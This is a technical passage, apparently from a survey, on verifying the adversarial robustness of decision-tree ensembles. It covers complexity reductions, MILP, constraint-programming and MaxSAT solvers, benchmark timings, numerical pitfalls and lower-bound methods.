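Crossing the thresholds of a set of stumps takes a perturbation whose p-norm, raised to the p-th power, is the total weight of the matching items, and it lowers the sum by their total value. The attacker can therefore bring the sum to 0 or below exactly when some set of items weighs at most C and is worth at least D. This assumes that reaching a threshold counts as crossing it and that a sum of 0 gives a negative label. The published proof mixes strict and non-strict inequalities, but the argument holds with these conventions. A fast exact algorithm for stumps would therefore solve the knapsack problem quickly too.

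The same reduction does not show that the problem is hard under l_0 or l_∞. Under l_0 every feature has the same weight, so the knapsack problem can be solved by sorting. Under l_∞ the features do not share a capacity.

The knapsack problem does have a practical algorithm when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. It fills in a table of the best value for every capacity, adding one item at a time. Wang and colleagues adapt this method, known as dynamic programming, to stumps. Suppose that the original label is positive. Let L(b, j) be the lowest sum that the first j features can produce with a budget of b, and let h_j(a) be the lowest value of g_j when feature j has a budget of a. Then

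L(b, j+1) = min over 0 ≤ a ≤ b of [ L(b − a, j) + h_{j+1}(a) ]

For l_1 the budgets are distances, and for other finite p they are p-th powers of distances.

Budgets can be any real number, so an exact table could need exponentially many entries. The practical version considers only multiples of a step ν:

L(sν, j+1) = min over t = 1, …, s of [ L((s − t + 1)ν, j) + h_{j+1}(tν) ]

The two shares here add up to s + 1 steps instead of s because an attacker's best split of the budget may fall between grid points, and the extra step leaves room to round both shares up. The table therefore never overstates the lowest sum, so a positive final entry proves that the label holds. If the final entry is not positive, the input may still be robust.

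A finer grid gives a better bound. On the three stumps in l_2, where the budgets are squared distances, a step of 0.05 proves that no perturbation of size up to 0.316 changes the label. A step of 0.02 raises this to 0.4, and a step of 0.01 gives the exact distance of 0.424.

Wang and colleagues compared the dynamic program with an exact MILP in l_1, using ensembles of 20 stumps on five datasets. The verified errors differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the dynamic program was 40 to 120 times faster. The MILP took about a tenth of a second per input, so exact computation is practical for ensembles this small. The speed matters more in training, where Wang and colleagues need bounds for every training example each time they add a stump.

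### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

In their 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues instead train ensembles of deeper trees that are easy to verify. Their example has three trees that test x1 against 10, 12 and 17. Suppose x1 is 11 and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering x1 can make the first tree misclassify the input and raising it can make the second do so, but no value within reach does both, so the majority vote is safe. Testing the trees one by one would therefore overstate the ensemble's vulnerability.

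They rule out such conflicts with what they call the large-spread condition. An ensemble is large-spread for a budget ε if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. In the example, 12 and 17 are far enough apart for a budget of 2, but 10 and 12 are not.

An attacker with budget ε can move a feature past a threshold only if the threshold is within ε of the feature's value. Two thresholds more than 2ε apart cannot both be that close, so each feature can help to attack at most one tree. The smallest attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and adding them together gives a perturbation that fools all of those trees. Its size follows from the sizes Δ_i of the separate attacks:

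- ΣΔ_i for l_0
- the largest Δ_i for l_∞
- (ΣΔ_i^p)^(1/p) for finite positive p

In the 2023 paper, each tree casts one vote and the number of trees K is odd, so an attacker needs (K + 1)/2 trees to vote for the other label. The algorithm runs the single-tree method on each tree, which gives a distance of 0 if the tree already votes for that label. It then sorts the distances and combines the smallest (K + 1)/2 of them. For an ensemble with N nodes in total, this takes O(N + K log K) time in every norm.

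If the combined distance is at most ε, it equals ε*. If it is larger, the attacks may interfere with each other, and we can conclude only that ε* is greater than ε. The three-stump example is also a majority vote, but its two thresholds on x1 are only 0.2 apart, so it is large-spread only for budgets below 0.1. The method therefore cannot find any of its distances of 0.3 or more.

The condition is stricter for l_0. The l_0 size of the difference between two thresholds is at most 1, so it can't exceed twice a budget of one or more features. Different trees therefore can't share any features, but if they don't, the method works for every l_0 budget.

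### What large-spread training costs

Ordinary random forests are far from large-spread. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees broke the condition, because trees tend to reuse the same important features with the same thresholds. Their training method starts with a forest several times larger than needed and picks one tree at random. It then repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features, and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. To reduce conflicts in large ensembles, it can divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each group.

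Moving thresholds can make a model less accurate. The table shows results for 101 trees of depth up to 6 at the largest budget tested on each dataset. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every l_∞ change within the budget. The ± accounts for inputs that the verifier for ordinary forests could not decide within a second.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
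|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt vs. dress | 0.015 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable. That is fair for the digits, but the malware detector's error rate rises from 2% to 12%, which is hard to accept. On Webspam, the model loses nine points of accuracy and gains one point of robust accuracy. The loss there is smaller with smaller budgets, and accuracy is 0.91 at a budget of 0.0002.

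Large-spread ensembles are much faster to verify. Their verifier, CARVE, took 129 seconds for the whole MNIST test set. SILVA, a verifier for ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and could not settle 190 inputs within the limits of one minute and 64 GB of memory per input.

The guarantee depends on a budget chosen before training, so the method may not give ε* itself. On MNIST, 94% of the test inputs withstand every change of size up to 0.015. For these inputs, the large-spread condition guarantees only that ε* is above 0.015, unless the thresholds are further apart than training required. The method therefore gives the exact robust accuracy at the budget but can leave the average or median ε* unknown. A larger budget would determine more of the distances but would also force the thresholds further apart.

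### Boosted ensembles

In a majority vote, every tree counts equally, so the attacker picks the trees whose votes change with the smallest perturbations. Boosted trees output scores, so the attacker has to weigh the distance to a leaf against the change in score. In the small tree above, the input (9.1, 0.1) can move 0.9 to reach the score 0.3, which raises the sum by only 0.1, or move 4.9 to reach the score 0.8, which raises it by 0.6.

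Under l_∞, this choice is easy if the ensemble is large-spread. Attacks on different trees use different features, and the combined attack is only as large as the largest of them. The attacker can therefore choose the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree. Adding up these worst cases gives the exact answer in O(N) time. For ordinary ensembles, the same sum gives only a bound, because the worst leaves may be incompatible.

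For the other norms, the attacker faces a knapsack problem in which each tree offers several leaves and at most one can be chosen. For l_0, let M(i, q) be the largest total gain from the first i trees when at most q features change. The algorithm sets M(0, q) = 0 and then computes

M(i, q) = max { M(i−1, q), max over leaves of tree i with cost c ≤ q of [ M(i−1, q − c) + gain ] }

where c is the number of features that must change to reach the leaf. The input is robust if the final entry is too small to flip the label. For finite p, the costs are p-th powers of distances, and the algorithm multiplies them by a power of ten to get whole numbers. Rounding the costs down and the budget up keeps the table to a manageable size. No attack escapes this check, but it may flag some robust inputs as vulnerable.

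In the preprint of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) state that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) in every norm except l_∞. For finite positive p, this already follows from the stump reduction above, because each stump there has its own feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for every budget.

The claim for l_0 appears to be wrong. The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of integers add up to a given total, and it creates s features for each integer s. A ten-digit integer would need billions of features, so the construction takes exponential time in the number of digits, but an NP-hardness proof needs a polynomial-time construction. The l_0 table above also needs at most one more column than there are features, so filling it in takes O(Nd) time, which is polynomial.

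The large-spread condition reduces accuracy much less when the trees are boosted. The training method extends LightGBM, a library for boosted trees. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot use thresholds within 2ε of it on the same feature. In the later version of the paper, Calzavara and colleagues report no accuracy loss, to two decimal places, for l_∞ budgets on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and Webspam. For l_0 and l_1 budgets, the largest loss is 0.03, on Webspam. With 101 trees and an l_∞ budget of 0.0006, the boosted model has an accuracy of 0.97 on Webspam, compared with 0.85 for the majority vote.

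Large-spread models are sometimes less robust than ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST, with an l_1 budget of 0.15, robust accuracy is 0.66 for the large-spread model and 0.72 for the ordinary one. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller size of the best large-spread models.

The gain in speed also varies. With an l_∞ budget of 0.015 on Fashion-MNIST, checking 500 inputs took 4 seconds on a model of this kind, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. With a budget of 0.01 on MNIST, SILVA was faster, at 1 second against 13, since a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for a particular model.

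### Complexity by model and norm

General ensembles also become tractable if they have few trees or few features. Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes at most about n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller, for K trees with up to n leaves each and d features. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and two features, (2Kn)^d is about 41 million, while n^K has 151 digits. They prove this for l_∞, but the point-to-box formula extends it to the other norms, because the number of boxes to check is still polynomial when K or d is fixed.

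The table gives the time to analyse one input, where N is the total number of nodes in the ensemble. For single trees, and for stumps in l_0, the analysis computes ε* directly. For large-spread majority votes, it computes ε* only up to the budget. The l_∞ entries for stumps and large-spread boosted trees give the time to check one radius, and finding ε* requires a binary search that repeats this check.

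| Model | l_∞ | l_0 | l_p, finite p > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree with n nodes | O(n) | O(n) | O(n) |
| T stumps | O(T log T) | O(T + d log d) with sorted thresholds | NP-complete; a grid gives a lower bound |
| Large-spread majority vote of K trees | O(N + K log K) | O(N + K log K) | O(N + K log K) |
| Large-spread boosted trees | O(N) | O(Nd) | NP-hard; practical if costs are small whole numbers |
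| Any ensemble with a fixed number of trees or features | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Any ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

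## Computing the exact distance for a general ensemble

An ordinary random forest or boosted ensemble lacks the structure that makes ε* easy to compute for a single tree or a large-spread ensemble. We can still compute ε* exactly by encoding the problem for a general-purpose solver, which searches the leaf tuples and rules out most of them in groups. This often takes seconds but occasionally takes more than a day.

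### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by turning 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three true/false variables with "or", any of which may be negated, as in "A or not B or C". 3-SAT is itself NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all other NP-complete problems.

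The construction represents each variable by a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each clause by a tree. The clause above is false only when A is false, B is true and C is false. Its tree tests the three features in turn, and the path for that combination ends in a leaf worth −m, where m is the number of clauses. All other leaves are worth +1. The trees therefore sum to m if every clause is true, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. So the ensemble labels an input positive exactly when that input solves the 3-SAT problem.

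Any truth assignment can serve as the input. If its label is positive, it already satisfies the formula. If its label is negative, ε* is finite exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. Deciding whether a perturbation of any size changes the label is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, whatever the norm.

This also rules out polynomial-time approximation within any fixed ratio, unless P = NP. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned a value between ε* and 10 ε*. It would return a finite number exactly when ε* is finite, and so would solve 3-SAT. The same argument works for any other fixed ratio.

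In practice we usually know that a label change exists, because the data contain both classes, but knowing this does not help with most norms. We can add a feature to the construction, with a stump that outputs 0 up to a distant threshold D and m² + 1 beyond it. The clause trees never add up to less than −m², so crossing D always flips the label. If the input codes false as 0 and true as 1, the input's l_∞ distance is at most 0.5 when the 3-SAT problem has a solution and exactly D when it has none. With D = 1,000, an algorithm accurate to within a factor of 1,000 could tell the two cases apart, and we can make D as large as we like. A similar argument works for l_1 and l_2, but not for l_0, because crossing D counts as only one changed feature.

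These results concern the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the problem may be much easier for the ensembles people actually train. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, better algorithms and hardware have also combined to make MILP solvers three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s.

### The problem as a mixed-integer linear program

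Kantchelian and colleagues express ε* as a MILP with variables for the thresholds and the leaves.

Each distinct threshold η on a feature gets a binary variable z, which is 1 if the changed input is at most η on that feature and 0 otherwise. Trees that share a threshold share its variable. A feature value that is at most 0.3 is also at most 0.5, so the variables for one feature, in increasing order of threshold, must satisfy z_1 ≤ z_2 ≤ … ≤ z_K. This constraint reduces the 2^K possible assignments to K + 1, one for each of the intervals the thresholds create.

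Each leaf gets a variable y between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. At every split with threshold variable z, the variables of the leaves on the left may add up to at most z, and those of the leaves on the right to at most 1 − z. If z is 1, the leaf variables on the right must all be 0. Once every z is 0 or 1, each split rules out the leaves on one side, so a single leaf remains and its variable must be 1. The leaf variables therefore always take whole values, and the solver needs to branch only on the threshold variables.

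The small tree from the previous section makes a good example. It tests x1 ≤ 10, then x2 ≤ 5 on the left and x2 ≤ 8 on the right. If z_1, z_2 and z_3 stand for these tests and y_1 to y_4 for the leaves with scores 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the constraints are:

- y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4 = 1
- y_1 + y_2 ≤ z_1 and y_3 + y_4 ≤ 1 − z_1
- y_1 ≤ z_2 and y_2 ≤ 1 − z_2
- y_3 ≤ z_3 and y_4 ≤ 1 − z_3
- z_2 ≤ z_3

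One more constraint forces the label to change. The ensemble's output is Σ v_i y_i, where v_i is the value of leaf i. If the original sum is negative, the program requires Σ v_i y_i ≥ 0, and if it is positive, the reverse inequality. The small tree's cut-off is 0.5, so its constraint is 0.2y_1 + 0.8y_2 + 0.3y_3 + 0.6y_4 ≥ 0.5.

That leaves the objective. For finite positive p, Kantchelian and colleagues minimise the p-th power of the distance, because this is a sum over features. A feature either stays where it is or moves to the nearest edge of another interval, so its contribution can take only K + 1 values. If the thresholds above the current value x are η_1 < η_2 < …, the cost of crossing them one after another is

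(η_1 − x)^p, then (η_2 − x)^p − (η_1 − x)^p, and so on.

Each of these numbers becomes the weight of the matching 1 − z. For thresholds below x, the weights multiply z instead, since z changes from 0 to 1 when the feature drops to the threshold or below. In the small tree with the input (9.1, 0.1), the l_1 objective is 0.9(1 − z_1) + 4.9(1 − z_2) + 3(1 − z_3). The last weight is 3 because a feature that has moved 4.9 to reach 5 needs to move only 3 more to reach 8. The minimum is 4.9, as before.

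The objective stays linear even for l_2, because the program uses squared distances only as fixed weights on the variables. For l_0, crossing the nearest threshold on either side adds 1 to the objective, and crossing further ones adds nothing. For l_∞, the program minimises a new variable B, with a constraint for each feature that its l_1 term is at most B.

### The three stumps as a program

For the three-stump example at (0, 0), let a, b and c equal 1 when x1 ≤ 0.3, x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.3 respectively. A stump outputs −1 if its variable is 1 and +1 if it is 0, so we can write the outputs as 1 − 2a, 1 − 2b and 1 − 2c and leave out the leaf variables. In l_1 the program is:

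- minimise 0.3(1 − a) + 0.2(1 − b) + 0.3(1 − c)
- subject to a ≤ b
- and 3 − 2(a + b + c) ≥ 0
- with a, b and c each equal to 0 or 1

The last inequality means that at most one of the three variables can be 1. The cheapest choice is a = b = 0 and c = 1, which moves x1 past 0.5 and costs 0.5. Other norms change only the objective:

| Norm | Objective | Minimum | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | (1 − a) + (1 − c) | 1 | 1 |
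| l_1 | 0.3(1 − a) + 0.2(1 − b) + 0.3(1 − c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l_2 | 0.09(1 − a) + 0.16(1 − b) + 0.09(1 − c) | 0.18 | 0.424 |
| l_∞ | B, where 0.3(1 − a) + 0.2(1 − b) ≤ B and 0.3(1 − c) ≤ B | 0.3 | 0.3 |

MILP solvers use a method known as branch and bound. The solver first lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The minimum of this relaxed program can't exceed the true minimum. If a variable comes out fractional, the solver fixes it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves both. It discards a branch that has no solution or whose relaxed minimum is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. For the l_1 program above, one possible search goes as follows:

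| Fixed so far | Relaxed minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | Branch on a |
| a = 1 | No solution | Discard |
| a = 0 | 0.4 | Branch on b |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.5 | Keep: c = 1, so all values are whole |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.45 | Branch on c |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 | No solution | Discard |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | 0.6 | Discard, since 0.6 is above 0.5 |

The formulation matters because the solver can discard branches early if the relaxed minimum lies close to the true one. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid "big-M" constraints, which use a large constant to switch a condition on or off, because these tend to make the relaxation weak.

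With more than two classes, it is enough to compare the original class with one other class at a time. Chen and colleagues take the trees that score the two classes and flip the signs of one group, which gives a two-class problem with twice as many trees. The smallest distance over all the other classes is ε*. The other class does not need the highest score of all in any single run, because the label changes once any class overtakes the original one.

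### How long the program takes

In their paper on robustness verification, Chen and colleagues ran this MILP on boosted ensembles in l_∞. The table gives the average time per input for six of their nine datasets, with ordinary training and with a robust training method.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.012 s | 0.009 s |
| ijcnn1 | 4.64 s | 2.52 s |
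| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 23 s | 92 s |
| covtype | 355 s | 305 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19 min | 41 min |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 59 min |

At 68 minutes each, 500 inputs from HIGGS would take more than three weeks. Chen and colleagues used 50 inputs instead of 500 for the slowest models, which makes those averages less precise.

Robust training made exact solving slower on some datasets and faster on others. In the most extreme case, Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a boosted model of 1,000 trees against l_0 changes, and the solver was still opening new branches after a day on a six-core machine. They instead gave it a good starting solution from a fast attack and reported the best solution it had after an hour. That solution's distance is only an upper bound on ε*, so it may make the hardened model look more robust than it is. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* recommends considering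 verification time when choosing a training method.

### Optimal counterfactual explanations

Finding an optimal counterfactual explanation is the same minimisation with a target class and, usually, extra constraints. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, show that a MILP can include logical rules of the form "if x1 is true, x2 must be true". To get ε* from such a solver, we have to switch off the optional constraints, weight all features equally, run the solver once for each other class and keep the smallest result.

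Parmentier and Vidal also found a more compact program, which they call OCEAN. An input visits only one node at each level of a tree, so one binary variable per level can record whether it goes left or right. A forest of 100 trees of depth 5 then needs 500 binary variables, although it may have 3,100 splits. The other variables are continuous. One unit of flow enters each tree at the root, and the binary variable at each level closes either all the left branches or all the right ones, so the flow cannot divide and ends in a single leaf.

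They compared OCEAN with an older integer program by Cui and colleagues, using forests of that size on eight datasets and the l_1 distance. OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds per input on average. The older program was slightly faster on one dataset but exceeded the limit of 900 seconds on two. Its size partly explains the longer times. On a census dataset, its constraints had 163,605 non-zero terms, compared with 18,330 for OCEAN. A heuristic in the same test returned distances 1.4 to 31.7 times the optimum on six datasets and found no valid explanation on the other two, so exact solving can greatly change the reported distance.

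### Other exact solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic can be satisfied. For a tree ensemble, the formula requires the input to follow the splits, the sum to have the opposite sign and the distance to be at most ε. Binary search over ε then narrows the interval containing ε* to the required precision. MACE, a counterfactual method that Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, works this way.

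The precision of the search can matter a lot. Parmentier and Vidal ran MACE with a precision of 0.001, and most of its distances were within about 20% of the optimum, but they were 6.1 times the optimum on a credit card dataset with trees of depth 3, and 7.6 times on a spam dataset with 10 trees. A likely cause is that 0.001 is too coarse when the distances are very small.

MaxSAT solvers work with true/false variables only. They take hard clauses, which must hold, and soft clauses, each with a penalty for breaking it, and minimise the total penalty. The l_1 version of the three-stump example translates directly:

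- Hard: b holds if a does.
- Hard: at most one of a, b and c holds.
- Soft: a (penalty 0.3), b (penalty 0.2) and c (penalty 0.3).

Breaking the soft clauses for a and b gives a penalty of 0.5, the same minimum as before. This encoding suits a majority vote, because counting votes is close to pure logic. It becomes much larger when the leaves hold decimal scores, because expressing their sum takes many clauses.

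Khouna and colleagues introduce CPCF, a constraint programming method that gives each numerical feature one variable for the interval it lies in. Constraint programming needs neither true/false encodings of numbers nor linear inequalities. In the example, x1 has intervals 0, 1 and 2 at l_1 distances of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and x2 has intervals 0 and 1 at distances of 0 and 0.3. The solver repeatedly removes values that can no longer be part of a solution. If it keeps x2 in interval 0, both stumps on x1 must output +1, so only interval 2 remains for x1 and the distance is 0.5. If it moves x2 to interval 1, x1 must still reach at least interval 1, and the total is 0.6. The distances come from a lookup table, so switching to another norm mostly means changing the numbers in the table.

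Chen and colleagues turn the yes/no question into a search for cliques, which are sets of graph nodes that are all connected to each other. Each leaf whose box comes within ε of the input is a node, and an edge connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. When every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point, so a clique with one leaf from each of the K trees is a valid leaf tuple. The label can change within ε if and only if the leaf values in some such clique have a sum with the opposite sign.

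To list the cliques, the algorithm finds all overlapping pairs of leaves from the first two trees and replaces each pair with the box they share. It then combines these boxes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. In the three-stump example with an l_∞ radius of 0.4, the leaf for x1 above 0.5 is out of reach. The first two stumps give four boxes, and each overlaps the one remaining leaf of the third stump. The leaf values in the clique for x1 and x2 both above 0.3 sum to +1, so the label can change. For other norms, the algorithm must also check the distance to the shared box, which can be out of reach even when each leaf is within reach.

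With at most n leaves per tree and d features, this takes min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time, the bound given in the previous section. The first term holds because there are at most n^K ways to choose one leaf from each of the K trees. The second holds because a graph connecting overlapping boxes, with m boxes in d dimensions, has at most on the order of (2m)^d maximal cliques, and here m is at most Kn. For larger ensembles, stopping the merging early gives a lower bound on ε*.

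All these methods return one nearest input, which is enough to compute ε*. Finding every nearest input is harder. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert a majority-vote forest into a logical circuit that can be used to compute all the shortest ways to flip a decision. They note that this takes more computation than encoding the forest for a SAT or MaxSAT solver. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that listing all the nearest inputs in l_0 may be infeasible. Even the three stumps have infinitely many nearest inputs in l_0, because changing x1 alone to any value above 0.5 flips the label.

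### Which solver is fastest

In May 2026, Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, OCEAN, MaxSAT and MACE on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. They used random forests with hard voting (one vote per tree), random forests with soft voting (graded scores) and XGBoost ensembles. The standard model had 100 trees of depth up to 5. For each model type and dataset, they ran 250 searches with a limit of 900 seconds each. Most tests used l_1 distances, and the times include both building the solver's model and solving it.

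MaxSAT was the fastest on hard-voting forests, where it also solved the largest share of inputs. On soft-voting forests and XGBoost, CPCF was the fastest and MaxSAT was far slower. MACE was always much slower than the best methods and does not support XGBoost. CPCF and OCEAN both solved more than 99% of the searches for every type of ensemble, so exact distances are practical to compute for models of this size.

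The table shows median times in seconds for soft-voting forests without plausibility constraints. Each category of a categorical feature counts as a separate feature.

| Dataset | Features | CPCF | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 41 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Credit card | 14 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| German credit | 19 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Online news | 59 | 6.3 | 41.9 |
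| Phishing | 30 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| Spambase | 57 | 11.6 | 61.9 |
| Students | 43 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

CPCF is 2 to 12 times faster here, but much of its lead comes from building the model faster. Khouna and colleagues found that CPCF and OCEAN take similar time once the model exists. The trees stay the same across a test set, so anyone measuring ε* on the whole set can reuse most of the model. The time per input then depends mainly on solving, and the choice between the two methods matters less.

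CPCF scaled better than OCEAN as the depth increased from 3 to 8 or the number of trees from 10 to 500. On hard-voting forests, MaxSAT performed better over much of this range, though CPCF scaled better with the number of trees. The gap between CPCF and OCEAN was widest for l_2 distances on datasets with many numerical features, because the l_2 distance makes OCEAN's objective quadratic. The formulation of Kantchelian and colleagues would keep the objective linear, but the comparison did not include it.

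Khouna and colleagues also fitted a small decision diagram that predicts the fastest solver from the properties of the model and the data. It selects MaxSAT for hard-voting forests of moderate size and for datasets with many ordinal features, and OCEAN for some soft-voting models with a moderate number of thresholds per feature, especially when building time is excluded. It selects CPCF in most other cases. The diagram is right in 88% of the cases they fitted it to, but it may do worse on new ones.

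The comparison covers l_0, l_1 and l_2 but not l_∞, the norm used in most papers on robust trees, and the rankings may differ under that norm. All three program types can express an l_∞ distance. The OCEAN software library now offers MILP, constraint programming and MaxSAT solvers through one interface, so it is easier to try several on the same model.

### Numerical traps

A solver can return the wrong ε* even when it proves its answer optimal, because the model it solves differs slightly from the one that makes the predictions.

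One source of error is the guard value, which programs need because solvers accept "at least 0.3" but not "above 0.3". Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001, which is harmless for a distance of 0.3 but would be 13% of 0.00076, the average l_∞ distance that Chen and colleagues measured on the webspam dataset. A fixed guard can also push the input past the next threshold if two thresholds are very close together. Parmentier and Vidal avoid this by making the guard a small fraction of the interval that the feature enters.

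The safest way to report ε* is to take only the box from the solver and compute the distance to it with the point-to-box formula from the first section. The result then excludes the guard, which is needed only to produce an actual input to test.

The label constraint causes a similar problem. Kantchelian and colleagues define the positive label by a sum above 0, but their program also accepts a sum of exactly 0. With an even number of equally weighted votes, the solver could return a tie and report a label change that does not happen. Other programs require the new class to win by a small margin. If the margin is too large, the solver excludes boxes where the new class wins by less than that, and ε* comes out too high. If the margin is smaller than the solver's error tolerance, the solver may accept boxes where the label does not change, and ε* can come out too low.

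Khouna and colleagues therefore reduced OCEAN's margin from 10^−4 to 10^−7 and set the solver's tolerances to 10^−9. The OCEAN library's default margin for the MILP solver is 2^−16, about 150 times the margin they used, so the library may give slightly different distances unless the user changes the default.

CPCF needs whole numbers, so Khouna and colleagues multiply the scores by 10^9 and round them. This changes each score by at most 5 × 10^−10. Summing the scores of 500 trees could therefore produce an error of up to 2.5 × 10^−7, which is more than the margin. This is unlikely, but it becomes more likely in larger ensembles.

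The prediction software rounds numbers too. Scikit-learn converts inputs to 32-bit numbers but stores thresholds as 64-bit numbers. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.3 is about 0.300000012, so an input of 0.3 goes right at a threshold of 0.3, although the rule sends values of at most 0.3 left. XGBoost uses 32-bit numbers for both, but a solver that reads its thresholds from a rounded text file may place them slightly differently. Summing hundreds of leaf values also causes small rounding errors, which can change the label when the total is close to zero.

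Finally, the encoding may contain mistakes. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, an explanation library from the French laboratory CRIL, which hosts test files for those bugs. One bug concerned the rule for breaking ties, and others affected explanations for random forests and boosted trees.

We should therefore run every solution through the real model. If the label does not change, moving the input further into its box often fixes the problem. If the label still does not change, we can add a constraint that excludes the box and solve again.

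This check catches distances that are too low, but not those that are too high because the solver missed a closer box. To find these, we can run an attack on the same input, since any label-changing perturbation smaller than the reported ε* proves that the solver's answer is wrong. We can also compare two different solvers on a sample of inputs, as long as we compare the distances and not the inputs they return, because several inputs can be equally close. This probably explains why CPCF and OCEAN, which both solve the same problem exactly, returned plausible-looking inputs at slightly different rates on the breast cancer data (22% and 26%).

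## Proving a lower bound when exact solving is too slow

When an exact solver would take hours or days, a lower bound on ε* may be enough. It often takes only seconds to compute, even for models with hundreds of trees.

Suppose the original label is negative, so the ensemble's score is below zero. Let M(ε) be the highest score of any input within distance ε of the original. If M(ε) is negative, no change of size up to ε flips the label. Finding M(ε) exactly is about as hard as finding ε*, but an upper bound is enough, because if the bound is negative, M(ε) is too. Most of the methods below compute such a bound, and a tighter bound can prove a larger radius.

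### Treating the trees separately

The simplest overestimate takes the highest leaf value within reach in each tree and adds these values up:

U(ε) = Σ_k max { v_i : leaf i of tree k is within distance ε of the input }

Here v_i is the value of leaf i. The sum ignores whether these leaves form a valid tuple, so it can be too high but never too low. The sum changes only when the radius grows enough to reach another leaf, so we can sort the leaf distances and find the largest proved radius without a binary search.

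Chen and colleagues trace this bound to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), whose *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* introduced the verification tool VoTE. Wang and colleagues use the same kind of sum when training robust trees because it is easy to update as the ensemble grows.

For the three stumps, this is the crude verifier from the first section. U rises from −3 to +1 just beyond a radius of 0.3, so under l_1 it proves a lower bound of only 0.3, although ε* is 0.5.

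The bound can be much looser than that, even in l_∞. Suppose one stump outputs +1 if x1 is above 0.1, another outputs +1 if x1 is at most −0.1, and each outputs −2 otherwise. No value of x1 meets both conditions, so the sum never exceeds −1 and ε* is infinite. At x1 = 0, the bound proves a radius of only 0.1, because beyond that each stump can separately reach +1 at some value of x1.

### Relaxing the linear program

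The relaxed linear program that branch and bound solves first gives another lower bound. For the three stumps in l_1, this bound is the 0.375 from the previous section. The table compares it with the independent-tree bound and the merging method described below.

| Lower bound at (0, 0) | l_1 | l_2 | l_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trees | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.205 |
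| First two stumps merged | 0.5 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
| **ε\*** | **0.5** | **0.424** | **0.3** |

The relaxation gives a tighter lower bound than the independent-tree method in l_1 and l_2 but not in l_∞. It is loose because it counts partial threshold crossings. At an l_∞ size of 0.205, the relaxed solution counts both thresholds on x1 as 41% crossed and the one on x2 as 68% crossed, which is enough to bring the relaxed sum to zero. In the real ensemble, moving a feature 68% of the way to a threshold has no effect. Under l_∞, the relaxation can count partial crossings on all features at the same time.

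A MILP solver stopped early gives a better lower bound than the relaxation alone. The bound is the lowest relaxed minimum among the branches still open, or the objective value of the best solution found so far if that is lower. In the l_1 search of the previous section, it rises from 0.375 to 0.4, then 0.45 and finally 0.5. In l_2, the program minimises squared distances, so the lower bound on the distance is the square root of the solver's bound.

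### Merging groups of trees

Chen and colleagues tighten the independent-tree bound by merging trees in small groups, which rules out many impossible leaf tuples. Their exact clique search merges all the trees, but that takes too long for most ensembles.

For a given radius, the method works as follows:

1. Discard every leaf whose box is out of reach.
2. Divide the trees into groups of T, usually two to four.
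3. In each group, list every combination of one leaf per tree whose boxes overlap. Replace the combination with the box the leaves share, and give that box the sum of their values.
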